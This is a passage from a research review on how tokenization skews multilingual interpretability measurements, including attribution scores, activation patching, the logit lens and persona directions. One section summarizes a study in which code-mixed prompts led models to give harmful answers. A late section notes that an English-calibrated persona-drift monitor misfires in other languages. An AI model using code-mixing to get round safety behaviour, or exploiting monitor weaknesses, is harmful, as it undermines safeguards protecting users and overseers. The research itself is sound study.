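In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) reached a different conclusion with seven larger generative models. They kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is chance level.

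For GPT-2, explanations of Hindi text had win rates of about 65% using attention and 66% using gradients, although its tokenizer uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English. Hindi and English translations have about the same number of characters, so the token premium would be similar. French uses only 1.8 times as many tokens per character as English, but explanations of French text had win rates far below chance, at 15.8% using attention and about 15% using gradients. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenization alone does not explain differences in faithfulness between languages.

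The study's two Llama models, which share a tokenizer, provide better support for its conclusion. In French, attention explanations had a win rate of 80.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 44.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Both models split the text identically, so token counts can't explain the 36-point gap.

The contrast between Hindi and French is much less secure, because each language has its own sentiment data set. To check for this, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film review sentences into French and German:

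| GPT-2, attention | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data sets | 15.8% | 52.4% |
| Translations of the same sentences | 37.6% | 34.1% |

German was 37 points ahead on the separate data sets but slightly behind on the translations, so the paper does not rank languages. The translations did not include Hindi, so the paper's main contrast remains unchecked. The French figure may also be unreliable. Another analysis in the paper reports 49.0% for GPT-2's attention explanations in French with the same 20% budget, without explaining the difference. With that figure, French would be at chance level and the gap to Hindi would shrink from 50 points to 16.

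The Hindi result is hard to interpret for three reasons. The random baselines consist of scattered tokens, which in GPT-2's Hindi are often fragments of letters, so they may be unusually easy to beat. The study also cut every text off after 512 tokens, which leaves room for only about an eighth as much Hindi as English. Finally, GPT-2 may not be able to do the task in Hindi at all, since even in English its accuracy was only 52% on a two-way choice with the standard prompt. If it is guessing, even a faithful explanation of its answers is little evidence of how it understands Hindi.

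Win rates also depend on how the test removes tokens. As an alternative to deletion, Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts, which preserves the length. This changed some attention results substantially:

| Model and data | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Hindi | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-2, French | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 44.6% | 35.1% |
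| DeepSeek 7B, German | 43.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2, English inference task | 86.4% | 42.6% |

Switching methods moved five of 28 English comparisons over the 55% threshold for positive evidence of faithfulness. The win rate of GPT-2's attention explanations also varied with the prompt's wording, from 43% to 73% across five versions of an English sentiment prompt.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Zhao and Aletras compared different models on the same text in one language, while Basu and Chakraborty compared languages within one model. Together they support the modest claims that changing the tokenizer can change measured faithfulness, at least in French, and that a language's token count does not predict how faithful its explanations will be. Neither study can estimate how much of a faithfulness gap comes from tokenization, because there are so few languages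 and the data sets change with the language.

### Comparing scores on translations

Parallel text removes the difference in content. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used it instead of the deletion tests. They reasoned that a faithful method should highlight corresponding words in two translations of a sentence. They match each English word to its counterparts and add up the counterparts' scores, so "8pm" is compared with the sum for German "20" and "Uhr". They then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

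The result depended heavily on the method for combining the scores for the numbers in an embedding into a single score per word. For gradient times input, the average correlation over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French was 0.06 with the mean of these scores and 0.72 with the length of the vector they form. This complicates comparisons across languages, because only the mean preserves the property that justifies adding up the scores of a word's pieces.

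High agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that measures only the size of the model's internal activations, without using its prediction, reached an agreement of 0.70. Translations can evidently receive similar scores for reasons unrelated to the model's decision.

Agreement with English was lower for Thai (0.14), Urdu (0.25) and Swahili (0.27) than for the four main languages (0.36 to 0.41). Across the seven languages, agreement correlated with the model's accuracy (r = 0.83). Fragmentation could lower both agreement and accuracy, but so could a shortage of training text. Errors in matching words would also lower agreement.

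The same problem arises in safety research. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) compared English prompts with versions that mix English and another language. In one example, "destruction" had an integrated-gradients score of 0.92 in the English prompt, while its Hindi equivalent "nuksan" scored 0.33 in the mixed prompt, and the model gave a harmful answer. They conclude that the model no longer recognized the harmful intent.

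If the tokenizer cut "nuksan" into three pieces, an even split of the English score would give each piece about 0.31, so fragmentation alone could produce the drop. The fall in the score for "immigrants", the same English word in both prompts, from 0.87 to 0.41 is harder to explain this way. But the scores are scaled from 0 to 1 within each prompt, so a change elsewhere in the prompt could have lowered that score too.

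An experiment in the same paper is more informative because it changes the prompt and observes the answer. Translating only the most toxic word of an English prompt into Bengali led to harmful answers 28% of the time, compared with 64% for fully mixed prompts. A weaker response to that one word is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

Some comparisons hold tokenization fixed by design. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) adds up token scores over two documents, sometimes in different languages, and reports each document's share of the total. The document with more tokens could get a larger share for that reason alone, but the paper compares the shares for two kinds of answer within the same pair of languages, which largely cancels any advantage that is the same for both kinds.

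For each input, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, changed only the language in which the model explained its answer. They translated three English data sets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and asked two models to quote the words that supported each answer, then explain the answer in either the input language or English. They masked the quoted words to check whether the answer changed.

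When the explanation was in English, masking the quoted words changed the answer less often in all 24 combinations of language, task and model. For Hindi inference questions, one model's rate fell from 72% to 46%. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, and the input tokens were the same in both conditions, so neither ability nor segmentation of the input can explain the drop. Shorter quotations can't fully explain it either, because they would also make the quoted words less sufficient by themselves, and sufficiency rose in every case.

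Comparisons between the input languages are less controlled, even on this parallel text. With explanations in the input language, the same model's answers changed more often in Hindi than in English on the inference task (72% versus 66%) but less often on hate speech (62% versus 65%). There were no random baselines, and the test masks each token separately, so a word split into more tokens leaves more masks in a row.

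A decisive test would combine the strengths of these designs, using parallel sentences that the model classifies about equally well in both languages. It would score and remove matched words or phrases instead of tokens, compare the effect with that of removing random whole words with similar numbers of pieces, and repeat this with more than one way of removing text. It would then change only the segmentation, either by re-segmenting the same sentences or by using models that differ only in their tokenizers. If faithfulness measured per token changed but faithfulness measured per word did not, the difference would be an artifact of the test. If both changed, segmentation would be affecting how the model reaches its answer or how well the attribution method can explain it.

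## Patching and reading activations when token positions do not match

Attribution scores only estimate which inputs a model used. Activation patching tests this by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes too. At every layer, a language model holds one vector of a few thousand numbers for each token, called an activation. Patching takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a source text and save its activations.
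2. Run it on a target text, and at one layer replace one token's activation with a saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unpatched run.

In the notation of Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, the second step is:

h<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>(target) = h<sub>i′</sub><sup>(j)</sup>(source)

Here j is the layer, and i and i′ are the positions of the two tokens. Choosing positions is easy for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", which differ only in the fourth word. If copying the activation at "France" into the second prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation encoded the country. Token positions rarely match this way in translations, because languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word.

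### A hat in one token and in five

The toy tokenizer from the first section has a single token for "hat" but splits its Swahili equivalent, "kofia", into k, o, f, i and a. Models like GPT and Llama process text from left to right, so each activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. The activations at "k" therefore cannot yet represent the word's meaning, while those at "a" can because they depend on the whole word.

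A researcher who wants to copy the activation for "hat" into the Swahili run has no single matching activation to replace, because "kofia" is split into five letters. Patching at "k" puts a complete concept where the model normally has only the first letter, with four more letters still to come. Patching at "a" is more sensible, but it leaves the activations at the other four letters unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to them. Copying "hat" into all five positions creates a sequence unlike anything in the model's training.

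The layers may not match either. "Hat" enters the first layer as a complete word, while the model has to assemble "kofia" from five letters, probably over several layers. If a patch starts to work at layer 3 for English words and at layer 8 for Swahili ones, the delay could come from assembling the letters, even if the model represents their meanings the same way in both languages.

### The logit lens and the first piece of a word

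The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads activations without changing them. After the last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2, a family of models trained on about 90% English text. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers decoded to "flower" and only the last layers decoded to "花".

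The lens gives probabilities only for single tokens. It can give the probability of "hat", which is one token, but for "kofia" it gives only the probability of the first token, "k", which could begin many other words. The first token may even be only one byte of a character. Llama 2's tokenizer can encode 花 as one token or as three byte tokens, and the first of those bytes also begins 4,095 other Chinese characters.

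To allow for different segmentations, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could start the word, such as "f", "fl" and "flower". Dumas and colleagues also included synonyms from a multilingual dictionary, so that "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as French for "shop". Including synonyms avoids penalizing a language for having several good translations, but the sum is only an upper limit on the probability of the intended word. The limit is looser when the first pieces are shorter, so the sum overestimates the probability more in languages whose words are split into more pieces.

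Dumas and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by rejecting any pair of concepts whose words shared a starting token. This filter would be unusable for a language that the tokenizer splits into bytes. Every Devanagari letter begins with the same byte, so the filter would reject every pair of Hindi words.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, instead let the model finish the word and checked whether it was correct. This distinguishes "organ" from "organizer", which may share a first token. But they accepted only the dictionary's translation, so they counted "woman" as an error for the French "femme" where the dictionary had "wife".

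### Patching at the end of a word

The most common way to handle the "kofia" problem is to patch at the word's last token, where the model has processed the whole word. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts with five example translations and a sixth word to translate. In the source prompt, the sixth word was the German for "book", to be translated into Italian. In the target prompt, it was the French for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. They copied the activations at the last token of the German word into the last token of the French word, at a chosen layer and all later layers. When the chosen layer was anywhere from 0 to 15, the model usually answered with the Chinese for "book".

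The last token therefore carried enough of the concept to override whatever the earlier pieces of the French word still held. A failed patch would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean that the two languages do not share the concept, that the model stores part of the word at another position, or that it finishes assembling the word later. A successful patch can thus be good evidence of a shared concept in any language, but a failed patch is weaker evidence against one when the word is split into more tokens.

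In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found that patching at the last token had almost the same effect, on average, whether the source words, from five Indian languages, were written in their own script or in Latin letters. This is a useful check on the choice of position because changing the script normally changes the segmentation as well. The curves showing the probability of the copied concept at each layer had a divergence below 0.01, where 0 means identical. These curves average over 200 examples, so they could hide differences between individual words.

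### Patching at the end of the prompt

Researchers can also patch at the end of the prompt instead of at the word. Both runs have the same symbol there, such as a quotation mark or colon, so the positions match exactly. However, the activation at that position mixes all the information the model has gathered for its answer.

Dumas and colleagues used this mixture to see what arrives first. They copied the activation at the end of the German-to-Italian "book" prompt into the French-to-Chinese "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time:

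| Layer patched | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the copied activation specified Italian but not yet a book, so the later layers still retrieved "lemon" from the target prompt. From about layer 17, it specified both.

Multiple-choice questions make this approach usable on longer texts. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, studied questions that Llama 3.1 answered correctly in English but wrongly in translation. The English and translated passages had different numbers of tokens, but every prompt ended the same way and asked for a Latin letter such as A or B. The researchers copied the English activation at the last or second-to-last token into the other language's run.

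For 148 Italian reading questions, patching in activations from the matching English question at the second-to-last token of layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Because the activation might have carried only the letter of the correct answer, the researchers also patched from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the Italian questions, only the patch from the matching question corrected the answer, so the other 27.7% needed nothing specific to that question. Patching the last token at the last layer flips nearly every answer, simply because it copies the English prediction.

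The control makes this good evidence that the Italian run lacked information that the English run had, but the evidence can't show where that information was lost. The model may have failed to assemble an Italian word from its tokens, or it may have represented every word correctly but failed to connect them. The patching also covered only languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used the same idea to compare activations instead of copying them. They added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, after each sentence in 5,260 translated pairs and compared the activations at the end of that phrase. In the middle layers, the activations for translations were clearly more alike than those for unrelated sentences.

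### Which words survive the filters

The strictest solution is to keep only words that are single tokens in both languages. The position problem disappears, and the logit lens can read the whole word. Wendler and colleagues built their Chinese list this way, with 139 words. They then translated the words into other languages and dropped those that began with the same token as the English word:

| Language | Words tested | Single tokens in Llama 2 |
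|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 |

Applying the strict filter to every language would have left only 15 Russian words and one Estonian word. The researchers therefore had to use the sum of starting tokens for these languages, so the measurement method differs from the one used for Chinese.

Filtering for single-token words excludes even more material in running text. Wu and colleagues looked for positions in Chinese sentences where the next token was a whole word with a single-token English translation. In their example, a sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", only the word for "today" passes this filter. Llama 3 cuts the sentence into six tokens, splitting the word for "happy" in two and joining a grammatical particle to the word for "one".

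The surviving words are a biased sample. Words common enough to have their own tokens also tend to be common in the model's training text, so the model had the best chance to learn representations of them that are shared with English.

Suppose a model shares 90% of its single-token words with English but only 30% of its fragmented words. In one language 80% of words are single tokens, and in another 10% are:

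| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Words that are single tokens | 80% | 10% |
| Words shared with English | 78% | 36% |
| Shared, after filtering | 90% | 90% |

A filtered study would find no difference between the languages, even though the model shares more than twice as many words in one as in the other. The filter removes a measurement problem, but also the words in which fragmentation could do harm.

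Dumas and colleagues' looser method still selects for easy words. Their concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in basic English, and the main experiment used 41 of them as sources and 38 as targets. They acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently, as might words with no equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

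Some filters favor a finding of sharing between languages, but dropping French words that start like their English equivalents does not, because it removes cases such as "photographier", where a match could come from spelling alone.

### The detour through English

This research has led to the claims that models pass through English before producing text in another language and that they use concepts shared between languages. The first claim is well supported for models trained mostly on English, though the behavior reflects the mix of languages in their training data more than any fixed property of language models.

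In Wendler and colleagues' translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one was noticeably probable in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together. When it repeated French, German or Russian words, the English word's probability still rose first.

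The researchers suggest that tokenization explains this contrast, since all their Chinese words were single tokens and most words in the other languages were not. If so, keeping only single-token words would make the detour look smaller than it is. But Estonian doesn't fit this explanation, because it also overtook English in the middle layers in the repetition task, though only one of its 99 words was a single token. Short first tokens may have inflated the Estonian figure, so the question remains open.

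Two later results don't depend on single-token words. Wu and colleagues estimated how typical each vocabulary token is of each language, then applied the logit lens to every position in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. When English-dominated models read Chinese, the middle layers were closer to English. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, added up the probabilities of English function words while Gemma 3 translated sentences into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The total rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. Neither measure shows whether the English tokens had the right meaning.

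Which language, if any, dominates the middle layers varies with the training data. Wu and colleagues found that in Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the activations for English text were closer to Chinese in some layers. In BLOOM, which has a more balanced training mix, no language dominated the middle layers, and the tokens nearest to the activations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still had similar activations in BLOOM, so a shared representation doesn't have to rely on English.

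"Passing through English" also overstates what the lens can show. Wendler and colleagues found that the middle-layer activations of the largest Llama 2 overlapped with the output token vectors only about 20% as much as those vectors overlap with one another. The lens finds the tokens closest to an activation but doesn't show the rest of it. The researchers therefore describe the middle layers as using concepts that lie closer to English words, rather than the words themselves.

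### Shared concepts and the effect of averaging

The best evidence for shared concepts comes from another patching experiment by Dumas and colleagues. They averaged the activations at the end of the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the Chinese word for "book" rose higher than when they patched from a single language. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the concept less clear. The same happened in several other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5.

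They compare the improvement to a majority vote, in which averaging corrects errors from individual languages. As a control, they averaged five prompts that used the same pair of languages and found no improvement. But tokenization could also explain these results. The activation at the end of a word probably retains some trace of the last piece, such as its spelling. Averaging across languages blurs those traces because the last pieces differ, while the control keeps them because the word and its last piece are the same in every prompt. Averaging several re-segmentations of one word in one language would test this. If that also raised the probability, the gain would come at least partly from removing traces of the tokens.

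Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment at 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a small model for mainly European languages. They used 398 nouns instead of a few dozen and patched in averages from up to 42 language pairs. For most pairs of target languages, patching was at least as accurate as ordinary translation throughout training, so shared concepts must form early.

But the gains did not always reflect better translation. Without a patch, the model copied the French "coin" (corner) into English as "coin". Some patches led it to translate such words instead of copying them, or to choose another sense of an ambiguous word. An activation averaged over other languages presumably lacks the misleading French spelling, which would raise the score even if the model's concept of a corner were no clearer.

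How well a language connected to the shared concepts depended on its share of the training data. English made up half of the text for most of training, Spanish and French about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. The model could barely translate Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data. It did fairly well in Cantonese, which was also absent but resembles Mandarin.

The claim about shared concepts therefore still holds for common nouns in languages that a model has learned reasonably well. Successful patches show that sharing exists, and filtering could not have produced them. It is still unclear how far this sharing extends to rare or heavily fragmented words, and Körner and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training text.

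### Latin letters inside Hindi words

Most of these studies read only the first piece of the output word. Saji and colleagues applied the logit lens to every piece as the model generated it. They found that before the model produced a piece of a Hindi word in Devanagari, its late layers sometimes favored the piece's spelling in Latin letters. They call this latent romanization, and it almost never appears at the first piece.

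They counted each case where a Latin-letter piece had a probability above 10% at one of the last ten layers. In Gemma 2, this happened at most about 1% of the time for first pieces but up to 20% of the time for last pieces, depending on the layer and language. It occurred in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese.

Saji and colleagues interpret romanization as a bridge between shared concepts and the native script, and suggest that it may also help models cope with words that take many tokens. The rise in romanization from a word's first piece to its last fits a simpler account, in which romanization is a by-product of fragmentation. The first piece largely settles which word the model will write, and the remaining pieces spell it out. At that stage, a Latin letter for the same sound is close to the correct output, so it could easily appear in the lens.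 For the Hindi word "darwaza" ("door"), the lens shows fragments such as "w" and "aza". For pieces in the middle of a word, the researchers counted any part of the romanized spelling, even a single letter, as romanization. On this account, Chinese would be an exception because its words have few pieces and its characters do not spell out sounds letter by letter.

They also report that words appear one or two layers earlier when the model translates into romanized text than into native script. The shared-token problem makes this hard to judge. In one example, the lens shows "push", which begins "pushpam" (Malayalam for "flower") but is also an English word.

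### Separating language from content

Qian and Scherrer's study patches whole sentences at the end of the prompt and adds the controls that this position needs. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as from English into Chinese but not into Khmer. They then copied an activation from the good run into the bad one, using four variants:

- the activation from the same sentence
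- the activation from a different sentence
- the average over all the good runs
- the difference between the averages of the good and bad runs, added to the existing activation

Only the first contains the sentence's content. If all four have the same effect, the effect must come from something other than that content, such as the choice of language.

When the good run translated into English, all four variants switched Gemma 3's output to English at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, the matching sentence pulled ahead. In pairs where both runs translated into the same language, it raised the translation score by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. Specific languages other than English mostly emerged at layers 22 to 24. Two other models followed the same order:

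| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The one-layer gap between English and content is less clear in Llama, where the change was gradual and the matching sentence already had a small advantage at layer 13. In Gemma, a reading test also showed content arriving at layer 17, where the patch raised accuracy from 22% to 71%. But the comparison patches came from questions that could have a different correct answer letter. The test did not use Ravisankar and colleagues' control for the letter, so the increase may show only that the answer had arrived. The translation result is therefore better evidence about content.

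This order seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues' result, in which Italian arrived before the concept. The two results may be compatible, because Qian and Scherrer found that other well-resourced languages in Latin script could switch as early as English. A switch from Chinese to Italian would fit that pattern. Patching a Chinese prompt into an Italian one would be a better test. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the concept arriving before the language when models recalled facts.

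The patches succeeded much less often between similar languages:

| Language of the unpatched run | Language of the copied activation | Outputs that switched, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer | Chinese | 44% |
| Khmer | Hindi | 42% |
| Nynorsk | Swedish | 12% |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 8% |

When the copied activation came from a run into English or another well-resourced language in Latin script, 68% to 94% of outputs switched.

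Part of this contrast could come from the method. The researchers altered the activation only while the model generated its first token. A first token in Chinese characters commits the model to leaving Khmer. But a Swedish sentence and its Nynorsk translation can both begin with "Han" ("he") or "Den" ("it" or "the"). The patch could succeed without changing the first token, and the model would then generate the rest unpatched, from a prompt whose examples were all in Nynorsk. Sharing a script can't be the whole reason, since patches from English easily switched Nynorsk outputs. But English sentences usually begin with different words from their Nynorsk translations, so the first-token explanation could still hold.

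Qian and Scherrer caution that a failed patch does not show the signal is absent, because the model may encode it at other positions. Their logit lens results independently support the late timing, since letters found in only one of two closely related languages separated only from layer 24 onward. The switching rates need a further test, such as patching at every output step or starting at the first word where the two translations differ.

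## Averaged activations and concept directions

Activation patching works on one pair of texts at a time. To find how a model represents a general concept, such as truth or harmfulness, researchers collect many texts that have it and many that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The result is a vector whose length shows how far apart the two groups are. Researchers compare vectors from two languages using cosine similarity, which ignores length. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

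*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) built such a direction from true and false statements. The direction classified new statements about as well as those from more complex methods, and altering activations along it changed the model's answers more than altering them along the others did.

### The last token or all of them

Researchers have to choose which tokens' activations go into the average. Marks and Tegmark used only the full stop, because their patching experiments indicated that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. When they used the last word instead, statements with the same last word, such as "China", sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false. Many studies of harmfulness also take activations from a position at the end of the request.

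Other researchers average over every token. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, built directions for 19 languages by subtracting the activations for English text from those for translations. Averaging worked consistently better than using only the last token. But they judged the directions by how much adding them improved the model's answers, which doesn't show that the averages are comparable between languages.

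Reading the activation at one token position gives a single activation per text, regardless of the text's length in tokens. Averaging activations across a text weights each token equally, so the result depends on how many tokens carry the concept and how many do not.

### One token in two, one token in six

Suppose a concept adds a vector **c** to the activation at one token and leaves the others unchanged. If *k* of a text's *n* tokens carry the concept, the difference of averages is:

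direction = (k ÷ n) × **c**

If **c** has length 12 and one of a text's two tokens carries the concept, the averaged difference has length 6. Suppose the tokenizer cuts the same text in another language into six tokens, and still only one carries the concept. The averaged difference then has length 2, a third as long, although the concept is equally strong in both languages.

Both vectors are multiples of **c**, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1, and pure dilution shortens the vector without changing its direction. Dilution occurs only if the extra tokens don't carry the concept, so if a speaking style affects every token equally, splitting the text into more tokens doesn't shorten the vector.

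Dilution can change the direction of the difference vector if the two groups of texts also differ in some other way. Suppose they also differ in style, and this adds a component of length 3 at right angles to **c** at every token. The difference is then (6, 3) in one language and (2, 3) in the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The diluted vector is still much shorter, with a length of 3.6 compared with 6.7.

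Fragmentation can lengthen a direction. For reasoning tasks, Kirtane and Huang kept the reasoning in English and translated only the question. If the question and the reasoning each take 60 tokens, half the tokens are in the target language. If the tokenizer instead splits the translated question into 180 tokens, the share rises to three-quarters, and the language direction could become 50% longer.

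Comparing averages directly, without subtracting one from another, creates a different problem, because unrelated texts can look more similar the more tokens they have. Activations in a language model tend to share a common component. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that averaging over n tokens leaves this component intact but shrinks the token-specific parts in proportion to 1/√n. If the two parts start out equal in magnitude, two unrelated one-token texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and two unrelated four-token texts about 0.8. Subtracting one average from another removes the common component.

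This may affect the similarity of a language's activations to English, which was the best predictor of benchmark scores in Uppadhyay and colleagues' analysis. Their similarity measure avoids the length effect when applied to individual tokens, but that requires matching tokens, which translations don't have. They instead averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens before measuring similarity.

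### The assistant persona in 31 languages

The fullest test of these issues concerns a model's persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without instructions to play a role, such as a ghost or a pirate. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each response, then subtracted the role-playing average from the default one. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual helpful character.

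Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated this in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, translated by a language model, and kept only responses that another model judged fully in character. They estimated each language's amount of training text from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive.

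| Share of Common Crawl | Mean cosine similarity to the English direction | Responses fully in character |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 68% |
| Below 0.1% | 0.577 | 38% |

The similarity ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Directions from languages with less text were also shorter. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single assistant representation across languages.

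Random variation between runs can't explain the low figure for Swahili. Directions from two independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If both languages had the same underlying direction, noise of this size would lower the similarity between the two languages only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. Translation errors could lower it further, since nobody checked the translations by hand.

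The languages do share part of the representation. Yoo and colleagues identified the vocabulary tokens that a direction makes the model more likely to produce, and in 26 of the 31 languages the leading token was "recommendations" or "policies".

### Fertility and Common Crawl share in one regression

Averaging over many uninformative fragments might produce directions that are shorter and less similar to the English one, so the researchers measured each language's fertility on the 50 questions, in tokens per character, and included it in a regression with Common Crawl share. Below, "length" means the length of the direction, and "similarity" means its cosine similarity to the English direction.

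| | Length | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Common Crawl share | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Correlation with fertility | −0.755 | −0.875 |
| Effect of share, controlling for fertility | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |
| Effect of fertility, controlling for share | not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

Fertility alone predicts similarity better than Common Crawl share alone. When the regression includes both, fertility still predicts similarity but no longer predicts length. Simple dilution would produce the opposite pattern, because it shortens a direction without turning it. The result is therefore evidence against dilution as the main reason for the differences, but not against every effect of tokenization. Fragmentation might change how the model represents a persona, in which case it would be a mediator and the regression should not control for it.

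The contrast between length and similarity is less certain than the p-values suggest. They imply that fertility's effect on length is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.2. The interval for similarity runs from about −0.7 to −0.1, so the two intervals overlap, and the data are still consistent with some dilution. The intervals are wide partly because the two predictors are strongly correlated. The reported figures imply a correlation of about −0.65, at which 30 languages give about as much information on either effect as 17 would if the predictors were uncorrelated. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that correlated predictors make their own estimate for fertility less certain too.

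More languages would narrow the intervals, but fertility and training data would still tend to be correlated. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports that Ukrainian needs 15% to 18% more tokens per word than related Slavic languages, and attributes this to Ukrainian having two to six times less training text than Polish. Common Crawl share is also only a proxy for Qwen's training mix, which is not public. If fertility reflects that mix in ways that Common Crawl share doesn't, the regression will attribute an effect of training data to fertility.

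Tokens per character is also a poor measure of fragmentation across scripts. It makes Chinese look heavily fragmented, although the token premium for Chinese in Qwen3 is only 1.03. Chinese has the longest direction of the 31 languages, 28.3 compared with 23.2 for English, and an unusually low similarity of 0.621. In the regression it therefore looks like a fragmented language whose direction has rotated but not shortened, a pattern that counts against dilution.

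Yoo and colleagues also repeated the analysis using tokens per word as the measure of fertility in the 26 languages that separate words with spaces, which leaves out Chinese, and report the same result. They don't give fertility's own effects, but these are proportional to how much adding fertility lowered the effect of Common Crawl share, which fell from 0.828 to 0.649 for similarity and from 0.917 to 0.826 for length. Fertility therefore still mattered more for similarity than for length, but only about twice as much, compared with nearly five times as much in the full set.

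Neither fragmentation nor a lack of text can easily explain the Chinese direction. The researchers suggest that training Qwen to follow rules on politically sensitive topics in Chinese may have changed its persona in that language, though they have not tested this.

Re-segmenting the English responses would separate the explanations better than another regression. Researchers could split the saved responses into shorter valid tokens until the token count matched that of the Hindi responses, then recompute the English direction. The text and the amount of training data would stay the same, so any shortening or rotation of the direction would come from the segmentation, although part of the effect could arise because the new segmentation is unfamiliar to the model.

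### Controls for response length and scale

Longer responses might also affect the averages. To check this, Yoo and colleagues cut every response to its first 96 tokens and recomputed the default state, the average activation when the model plays no role. This hardly changed the correlation between Common Crawl share and the default state's similarity to English (from 0.865 to 0.870) or its vector length (from 0.607 to 0.580).

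Cutting every response to 96 tokens equalizes the number of tokens but not the amount of content. Qwen3's token premium for Hindi is 4.56, so 96 Hindi tokens hold about as much content as 21 English tokens. The shortened test therefore compares a paragraph in English with little more than an opening sentence in Hindi. Cutting the responses after a fixed number of sentences would be fairer.

The overall size of activations explains part of the difference in length. Activations ranged in size from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese and tended to be larger in languages with more text. Dividing each direction's length by its language's activation size lowered the correlation with Common Crawl share from 0.904 to 0.820.

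The researchers also dropped the filter that kept only responses in character, so that every language had the same number of roles. The correlations stayed the same, at 0.908 for length and 0.774 for similarity. But without the filter, the data include failed attempts at role-play. These resemble the default state and are more common in languages with little text, so they would shorten those languages' directions for a new reason.

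Dilution could matter more for thresholds than for cosine similarities. Lu and colleagues monitor a conversation by measuring how far its activations lie along the English direction, averaged over the tokens of each turn. If only some tokens carry the persona, adding tokens that don't will lower this average. When Yoo and colleagues applied a threshold calibrated in English, the default states of all 30 other languages fell below it, so a monitor using that threshold would flag ordinary Hindi or Spanish responses as drifting out of character. Yoo and colleagues did not apply the fertility control to this measurement.

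### Features counted per token

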